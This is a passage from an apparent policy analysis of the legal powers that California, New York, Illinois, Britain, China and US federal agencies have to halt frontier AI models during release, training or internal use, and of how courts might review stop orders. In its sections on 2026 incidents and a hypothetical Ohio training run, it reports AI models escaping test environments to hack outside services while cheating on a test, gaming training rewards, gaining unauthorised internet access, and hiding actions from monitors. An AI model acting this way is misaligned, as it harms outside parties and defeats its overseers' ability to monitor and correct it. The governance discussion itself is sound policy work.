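A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The legislature's stated aim was "to create more transparency", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53.

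California's *SB 53* covers internal use of models. It describes a confidential channel through which large developers can send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of a model. These summaries do not restrict the model.

A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, under the enforcement section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). That section does not mention injunctions. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) mentions them only for whistleblowers who sue to enforce their own protections. Such an injunction might protect a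 whistleblower's job but would not stop the model that prompted the complaint.

### New York's two RAISE Acts

New York came closer to creating a power to stop AI systems, but later abandoned it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The first version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct.

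Under this version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, so an injunction could have stopped internal use as well as release. The definition excluded training, developing and evaluating a model. Unlike SB 1047, the bill required no safety protocol until just before deployment, so a developer had few duties it could violate during a training run.

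Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version, by its terms, took effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March, so New York may have had an injunction power over frontier models for about a week.

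The amendment replaced much of New York's RAISE Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The enacted law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), no longer prohibits deploying a model because it is dangerous, and it no longer contains the injunction clause. The most the attorney general can seek is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months.

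Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. This rule covers training and resembles the licensing rules for nuclear reactors, but the statement need only list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The law does not let the state reject a statement because a model is too dangerous.

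The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 over a year. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a year of penalties would be less than 0.1% of any covered developer's revenue.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. The department may add reporting and publication requirements, but the act's text offers little support for a rule that would let the department halt models.

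### Audits in Illinois

Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

In the version reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report describes any serious departure from the act's requirements and recommends improvements. The developer then publishes the report with redactions and sends it to the state.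 An auditor who found that a developer had ignored its own safety limits could report this but could not make the developer stop.

Illinois also copied New York's registration rule. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists civil penalties as the sanctions, with the same maximums as New York's: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

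### Court orders under older state laws

Older statutes might allow court orders that the newer ones don't provide for. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop business practices that break another law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets that state's attorney general seek an order against a business that repeatedly or persistently acts illegally. The RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

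An attorney general could use these laws to make a developer publish a missing report. She might also be able to stop a training run, because a developer that breaks its own safety framework violates the law in both states. If the developer had committed in its framework to halt training after a certain test result but carried on, she could ask a judge for an injunction enforcing that commitment. She would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone.

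But the company writes the framework and can weaken it. In New York it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its lawyers could also point out that New York's lawmakers passed an injunction clause and then removed it, which suggests they meant penalties to be the only sanction.

Even on the most generous reading, the frontier laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois do not reach a developer that keeps its promises. Suppose tests show that a finished model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The company publishes an honest summary of the results, follows a framework that allows release with modest safeguards, and files its disclosure statement on time. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have let an attorney general argue in court that the risk was unreasonable. Under the enacted laws, the attorney general would have no violation to allege. Congress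 may also override state laws of this kind.

### Anthropic's letter to California

In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that raised the possibility of emergency shutdown procedures and independent safety monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic replied on 15 October with a letter asking for a power that SB 53 lacks. The company wrote that officials should be able to go to court to block a model if a review shows that it poses a "serious risk" to the public, according to CNA.

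Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes a proposal under which independent evaluators would report the risks they found to the Attorney General. If the Attorney General concluded that a company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, the state could ask a court to suspend their use, internal use or further development.

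Anthropic's proposal would cover more of a model's life than SB 1047's main prohibition, because it includes further development. It would also be harder to trigger, because it requires an imminent risk, while SB 1047 required an unreasonable one. A state could probably show imminent risk for a released model that criminals were already learning to misuse. It would struggle to do so during a training run, when the developer could argue that nobody outside the company can use the model and that months of testing remain. The phrase CNA quotes, "serious risk", sets a lower standard, and a legislature would have to choose between the two.

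The evaluators would be less dependent on the companies than in Illinois, where each developer hires its own auditor. Anthropic suggests that developers pay into a state-run fund. Officials would rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could assign them to companies at random or in rotation. The evaluators would have access similar to that of the company's own risk staff, with limits on sensitive customer data and unrelated technical details.

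Reports differ on Anthropic's view of kill switches. In CNA's story, an early version of a Reuters report, the company opposed any requirement to build one for entire models. In the later version, Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, it warned only that such a requirement could give officials a false sense of security. In Infobae's account, Anthropic agreed that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, including those it uses internally, but said a whole model should be withdrawn only in extreme situations. In all three accounts, the company prefers narrower measures, such as disabling one misbehaving AI agent or cutting off one customer.

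Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design. In June it lost its two newest models because of a letter that offered no hearing, and it is now preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule requiring officials to go to a judge first would protect it against a repeat, at least from California. This interest does not make the proposal bad, since any developer would get the same protection and the state would gain a power over internal use and development.

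OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 20 October. According to Infobae, it supported shutdown controls and independent auditors inside companies but did not propose letting a government block a high-risk model.

### The promises OpenAI made to two attorneys general

OpenAI already has a body that can block one of its models, and that body exists partly because of charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. To restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices and charitable assets. Both oversee charities, and either could have challenged the plan in court.

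In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in return for written commitments. These allow the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to require the business to reduce a risk, including by halting the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

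The committee can therefore halt a release without showing that anyone has been hurt or that OpenAI has broken a law. But the committee is part of OpenAI's nonprofit, so its decision is not a stop order from a public authority. If the business ignored the committee, either attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken its commitments and ask a court to enforce them. An attorney general who thought the committee should have halted a release would have a much weaker case, because the commitments leave that decision to the committee.

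The committee also reviews safety practices during development, but the strongest measure listed in the commitments is halting a release. To stop a training run, the committee would have to argue that a pause was another way to reduce a risk.

Other states could not easily copy this arrangement. The two attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled a valuable business and wanted to change its structure. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not begin as charities, so no attorney general has the same kind of leverage over them.

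### Testing without compulsion in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after release, using access that developers grant voluntarily. No statute lets the institute demand access to a model, delay its release or order a developer to fix problems found in testing. The institute can warn ministers, but they have no frontier AI law to act under either.

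The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would bring large data centres under Britain's network security rules. It would also let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to act against a cyber threat or incident when national security requires it. A direction to disconnect or switch off data centre equipment could interrupt a training run.

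The power would suit emergencies such as hackers stealing a model's weights from a British data centre, or a model breaking out of its test environment and attacking the operator's systems. It would not suit a case where a model was learning dangerous biology on a fully secure network. Ministers also could not use it on data centres in the United States, where the leading American developers do most of their training.

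Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an older emergency law, is broader. It lets the government make temporary regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an emergency has occurred or is about to occur. A threat of serious damage to human welfare can count as an emergency, so ministers would not have to wait for casualties. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing laws might not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. No government used this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and ministers would find it hard to argue that a partly trained model was about to cause an emergency.

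In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. With a single regulator, the institute would know whom to call about an alarming test result. But the regulator could stop the model only if the bill explicitly gave it that power.

### China's filing system

Chinese authorities can block a chatbot's public launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any popular chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet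 regulator.

In practice a filing works much like a licence, though it is formally a lesser requirement. The regulator's local offices examine the documents and test the model, and a provider must complete the process before launching.

The assessment mainly concerns the model's output. Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. It also covers discrimination, false information and violations of other people's rights. A technical standard from February 2024 tells providers to test for this with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer nearly all of a second set of acceptable questions, so that a provider can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

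A model could pass these tests and still be very good at finding ways into a hospital's computers. The regulator could perhaps treat that ability as a threat to national security, which the measures also mention, but the tests it requires are mostly not designed to detect it.

After launch, the authorities can order a provider to correct violations, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it. The measures list further training as one way to do this, so an order under these rules is more likely to cause extra training than to prevent it.

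Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without going through the filing process. Once it plans a public service, it is responsible for its training data, which must come from lawful sources. Inspectors may ask about the data's origin, scale and type, but normally only after the model has been built.

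China's power over release is stronger than any in the British or US state laws in force. Its rules leave out development, as the EU's AI Act does, because both attach their main duties to offering a model to others. New York and Illinois mention development in their registration rules, but a developer can comply by filing a form. SB 1047 would have given a court the clearest grounds for halting a training run, but those grounds were limited to missing precautions and broken promises. Under all of these laws, a careful developer could have kept training a model that was becoming dangerous.

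## Stopping a training run or internal use

A model in training has no customers, so most of the powers described so far do not apply. The EU's AI Act excludes development before release, and a privacy order can remove only some of the training data. A finished model that only the developer's staff use is almost as hard to suspend. The company can run thousands of copies to write software overnight without an official's permission.

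Events in the summer of 2026 weakened one argument for leaving development alone, which is that a model cannot hurt outsiders until its developer releases it.

### Intrusions by models under test

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which it did not name. One of the models was an unreleased research prototype, according to Spencer Fane, and nobody had told either model to attack a real company.

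OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the same test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July incident, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra, a newer model, never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself and was about to sell Astra, so Astra's good result deserves more caution than GPT-5.6 Sol's bad one.

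The three intrusions by Anthropic's models also happened during tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in all these cases were running without cyber safeguards because the evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do. A model under test can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than the same model on sale.

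### The developers' own pauses

In response to the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company restarted the largest run on 28 August.

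Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause in training. It suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. It had taken similar steps before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

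In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore covered internal use as well as training.

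The developers could make these pauses narrow because they knew their own systems. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. An official writing a stop order would have to get that information from the company or order a much broader halt, which might stop the safety research that OpenAI chose to restart first.

Both companies present the pauses as their own decisions, and neither mentions an order or statute in its statements. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is good evidence that the Astra delay was OpenAI's own decision. The evidence is weaker for the other pauses, because BIS sends is-informed letters privately and an order might not have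 become public. The government may also have influenced Anthropic without an order, through the commitments the company made to the Commerce Department in June.

The pauses do not show that officials could have ordered them. In their August letter, the five senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use to restrict access to advanced models. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the United States has no legal authority to halt frontier AI before it becomes too dangerous. That claim is too broad for model releases, given the June export order, but much closer to the truth for a training run inside the country.

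A developer that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security requirements, but about three weeks later the September incident forced it to stop again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

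Pausing may also become more expensive. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. That averages roughly $1 billion a week, though much of the computing serves customers and would stay in use during a pause in training. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. It now distinguishes decisions within one company from setting the pace of the whole industry, which it thinks requires coordination with government.

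### Foreign staff and model weights

Without a power over training itself, an official might restrict something that training needs, such as people, chips or electricity.

BIS could try to use the deemed export rule to bar a developer from letting foreign staff work with a model's weights. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect the same evening.

Such an order would not stop the training run. American citizens and permanent residents could continue it, though a company that relied heavily on foreign researchers might have to slow down.

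The legal basis has weakened since June because the November 2026 chip rule removed the unused control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. BIS would have to rely on another provision and persuade a court that an unfinished model's weights are controlled technology.

Whether the law supports an order also depends on the reason for it. The Export Control Reform Act directs BIS to control exports when they would add to another country's military potential or when foreign policy requires it. A fear that foreign agents will steal the weights fits that purpose, but a fear that the model will evade its American developer's control does not, unless the official can show a foreign danger. The official might argue that a model able to copy itself onto a server abroad could cause an unlicensed export. That would be a reason to demand better containment, but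 the developer could address it by keeping the model securely isolated, without ending the run.

### Chips and rented computing power

The November rule gives BIS more control over training abroad. According to National Law Review, it requires a licence once a data centre supplies companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. A Chinese developer therefore could not easily train a frontier model on rented American chips without someone involved needing a licence.

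The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit, its operator needs permission for the change of use. Operators already doing this when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence. A developer could finish many training runs in that time, but BIS can act faster by letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the controls by citing the danger that foreign models will support military and intelligence work, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. BIS could probably refuse a licence for a Chinese model on those grounds without testing it. Its authority to refuse one only because the model might escape its developer's control is less certain. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part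 of the rule.

An American developer training in Ohio exports nothing, so the rule does not apply to it. BIS has more influence over American companies that build data centres abroad. Holland & Knight report that advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. BIS could try to add a condition to such a licence that a training run must stop at its request. The condition would cover only those chips, and BIS would still need a national security or foreign policy reason for it.

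If the computers are inside the United States, an official could ask the cloud company that owns them to cut off the developer. The company could do so within minutes, but without an order it might breach its contract. This option isn't available when the developer uses its own data centre.

### Electricity, air permits and land

A frontier training run uses enormous amounts of electricity, and the bodies that regulate power, air and land have strong powers over the buildings.

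The fastest of these powers concern electricity. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, provides for very large new customers (the threshold is 75 megawatts), including data centres, to reduce their use when the grid operator has to cut demand in an emergency. This could interrupt a training run almost at once, but only during a power shortage. The interruption might also be brief, because training software regularly saves a copy of the weights. The developer loses some hours of work and can continue from the last copy, at another site if necessary.

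Air permits limit what a site may emit. They matter most to developers that generate their own power, as xAI does in Memphis, Tennessee. It ran gas turbines there for about a year before the county health department granted it a permit for fifteen of them in July 2025, so lacking a permit does not necessarily stop a developer quickly. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act gives the federal Environmental Protection Agency emergency power over pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The agency can go to court or, if that would be too slow, issue an order lasting up to 60 days. It could use this power against dangerous exhaust, but the developer could resume training by connecting the same computers to the grid.

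Land-use rules are most effective before construction. A county can refuse planning permission for a data centre or temporarily stop accepting applications, usually over noise, water or the strain on local services. Once a data centre is operating lawfully, planning law generally protects it from later rule changes. A refusal could therefore delay the computing power for a future model by years without affecting the current training run.

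Fear of what a model might do would not normally be a lawful reason to use any of these powers. American courts treat a federal agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, and state and local bodies face similar limits. An inspector who found a real breach of an air permit could enforce the permit even if they privately worried about AI, but the developer would be entitled to resume as soon as it fixed the breach.

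### Midway through a run

Suppose an American-owned developer is on day 50 of a 100-day training run in Ohio. In internal tests, the model repeatedly tries to leave its test environment and hide what it has done. It hasn't reached any outside system or hurt anyone. The company wants to continue under closer monitoring. An employee tells an official at the Commerce Department about the situation.

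The official might never have heard about it otherwise. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Reassuring tests would not have proved much either. Anthropic found after the summer's incidents that it had no warning from its pre-release checks of misalignment this severe.

On the first day, the official can call the company and ask it to stop. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine the model if the company agrees. If the company refuses, BIS could send a letter that evening restricting foreign employees' access to the weights, on the doubtful legal basis described above. The run would continue with the remaining staff. The FBI could investigate if the model broke into someone else's computer, but a failed escape from the developer's own test environment is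 unlikely to be a crime.

Over the first month, officials could collect more information and increase the pressure:

- The President could demand records under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress has extended the Act beyond 11 December. A priority contract under Title I might occupy some of the company's computers, if the government had real defence work to give it.
- The Federal Trade Commission could ask a judge for an injunction. It would have to show a likely injury to consumers from a model that no consumer can use.
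- If the company were about to sell shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission could delay the offering. It could not block the offering because the business is dangerous, according to Common Dreams.
- California's Attorney General could sue if the company had promised in its published safety framework to stop after such a test result. A judge can grant a temporary order within days.

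The California suit probably has the best chance of stopping the run, but it depends entirely on what the company promised in its framework. If the framework allows training to continue under extra monitoring, the Attorney General has no breach to allege. The run reaches day 80 by the end of the month.

After six months, training has been over for more than four months. By then, BIS could have published a new control on the weights of models with certain abilities, and Congress could have passed one of the bills that cover development. Either might restrict what the company does next, but the company may already have been using the finished model to write code for its successor. If the company decides to offer the model to customers, the official is in a stronger position, because export controls and consumer law apply to more of the company's activity. Waiting for that decision is reasonable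 if the danger comes from malicious customers, but not if it comes from the model's own behaviour inside the company.

### Regulating the developer

The Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating frontier developers as companies. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law would have applied to the developer in Ohio before it started the run, and would still apply while it used the model internally.

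One argument for regulating AI companies according to their spending is that a model's features are a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in SB 1047. Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computing power another model used to produce training data. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for officials to track.

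A law could instead apply whenever a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that the law would give developers a reason not to look for them. The company in Ohio, for example, could have avoided such a law by not running its tests.

They also point out that some risks come from how a company operates. A developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other software and staff involved. Rules about a single model's properties would not cover many of these risks.

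A $1 billion spending threshold could miss developers that spend far less and thieves who steal a model's weights. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research, and a thief spends almost nothing on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role, and they see sparing small companies as an advantage. Sparing them is defensible while the most capable models come from a handful of very rich companies, but it would become harder to defend if developers that spend less caught up.

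Their proposal is about which companies a law should cover, and they take no position on what it should require. Congress would have to add a power to stop a training run. Banking law, one of the fields they cite for regulating companies, lets a federal regulator order a bank to end an "unsafe or unsound practice", for example. If the practice is likely to do serious financial damage before the normal procedure ends, the regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect on delivery. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside.

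A similar law for AI could let a regulator halt the Ohio run because the company's containment was inadequate, without proving what the finished model would do. But bank examiners can judge what is unsafe from a long history of failed banks, and AI regulators have far less experience to draw on. Officials who could call almost any practice unsafe could also use that power to punish a developer they disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that objection hard to dismiss, and such a law would need a much more precise definition of an unsafe practice than the one in banking.

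## Whether a stop order survives in court

A developer that receives an export control letter has no set procedure for challenging it in federal court, as a bank under a temporary order does, and may struggle to get a judge to consider it at all. No court has ruled on the June 2026 order, so predictions about the next order have to rely on older cases, many of them about export controls on other products.

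### The lawsuit over the June order

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic received the letter. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so they would have lost access even if Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the order while the case continued.

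Federal courts decide only live disputes in which the defendant has injured the plaintiff and the court can remedy the injury. Legion probably met this test, although Lutnick had not written to it. It had lost a product it relied on and would likely have got it back if the court had cancelled the order. Anthropic had more to lose but did not join the suit. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer negotiating with an agency has good reason not to sue it, so it may leave these challenges to its customers.

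The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims. Legion lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

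If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning the court could no longer give the plaintiff useful relief. Courts make an exception when a defendant has voluntarily stopped the conduct in dispute. Otherwise a defendant could stop when sued, have the case dismissed, and start again.

The dispute over 3-D gun files went on for years without a final ruling on whether the government could restrict them. In 2012 a company called Defense Distributed posted files that let people make plastic guns on 3-D printers. The State Department warned it the next year that it might have exported technical data without authorisation. The company took the files down, sued, and settled in 2018, but the dispute soon resumed. In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et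 al* (2023) that the remaining challenge to the State Department's controls was moot, because the department had transferred control of the files to the Commerce Department. Judge Robert Pitman refused to apply the voluntary-cessation exception because the department had published the change ten months before it became a defendant, after a review that began in 2015, and so was not reacting to the lawsuit.

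The June order is much harder to defend on these grounds. Lutnick dropped the controls while a suit was pending, by letter rather than by formal rule, and he reserved the right to reimpose them. Pitman also presumed that officials act in good faith when they change a policy, but a later Supreme Court case, *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), suggests this presumption has limits. The government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the information it then had, which is more than Lutnick promised. The Court unanimously held that this did not make the man's case moot, because he might face the same treatment again for the same conduct.

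Another exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", which suits an order that lasts only eighteen days. Legion would have had to show a reasonable expectation that the government would cut off its access again. It had a decent argument, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for litigation.

### Limits on review of export orders

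Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that skipped a required procedure. But under section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" that law's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions concern penalties for violations. These provisions therefore give an exporter a hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty for defying a letter, but no right to a hearing if it obeys.

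A company can still argue that the agency acted outside its powers (*ultra vires*), but this is much harder to prove. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that Americans generally need a licence to supply. The department had concluded that the company used forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld a lower court's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction.

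An *ultra vires* claim succeeds only if the agency obviously misread the statute, according to *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the growth of export controls aimed at individual companies. It describes a suit that FedEx lost under this test, after objecting that BIS held carriers liable for packages they did not know were restricted. The rule on transporting restricted items requires knowledge, but BIS relied on a rule against aiding violations, which does not. The article suggests that FedEx might have done better under ordinary review, which is less strict and would have let it argue that BIS's choice of rule was arbitrary.

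The strict test would make another letter like Lutnick's hard to challenge. The strongest objection to his order is that using a chatbot is not an export. A judge could agree with that and still think the department had made an honest mistake in reading an uncertain law. An order would be easier to challenge if the department had skipped a step that the statute plainly requires, such as the public notice process for emerging technologies that four House members asked about in June.

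Constitutional claims are more likely to get a full hearing, because courts do not assume that Congress meant to bar them unless it says so clearly. Section 4821 mentions only the Administrative Procedure Act, so arguments about speech and fair procedure matter more in an export case than in a dispute over, for example, a suspended permit. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion also argued that the models' output was "informational materials". That argument had an obvious weakness, because the protection for such materials is in the emergency powers statute, which Lutnick had not cited.

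### Old statutes and a new technology

Until 2024, when an agency defended an order in court, judges accepted its reading of its own statute if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. This rule was called the *Chevron* doctrine, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

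Courts may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, in *Governing AI R&D*, list what courts consider, including how thoroughly the agency studied the statute, whether its reasoning is valid and whether it has been consistent. BIS would do badly on consistency because of its old opinions on cloud services and its lobbying for the remote access bill. In the June letter, it also gave no reasoning that a judge could assess.

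The major questions doctrine makes a stop order even harder to defend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as letting it push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that a decision of such economic and political importance needed "clear congressional authorization" and that the "best system" phrase did not provide it.

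Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing system for AI models would raise a major question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict access to frontier models generally, so Congress would have to grant it. They wrote in September 2025, nine months before the order against Anthropic, and were mainly considering a permanent system.

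The government could answer that a temporary order against two models is a much smaller matter, which is a fair point if the reason for the order applies only to those models. But a judge would also ask what else the government's theory allows. If giving a foreigner access to a chatbot is an export, BIS could require a licence for nearly every American chatbot, because nearly all of them have foreign users. That would in effect be a licensing system for chatbots, which Congress has never voted for.

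The government has a stronger argument on national security grounds, because Congress often gives the executive wide powers over foreign threats. The tariff ruling weakens this argument, as the President had declared a foreign emergency and still lost. But the export statute has one advantage over the law in that case, since it expressly authorises export bans. The government would not have to argue that Congress meant to allow a ban, only that access to a model is an export.

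Other old statutes fit less well. Mark and Scher both object that the Defense Production Act is about securing supplies. They think it might let the President ration chips, which are arguably scarce, but would not let him forbid a developer from publishing its weights, which people can copy at will. The 1934 power over radio equipment would be even weaker under the major questions doctrine, because using it on data centres would shut down a major industry.

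### When a stop order restrains speech

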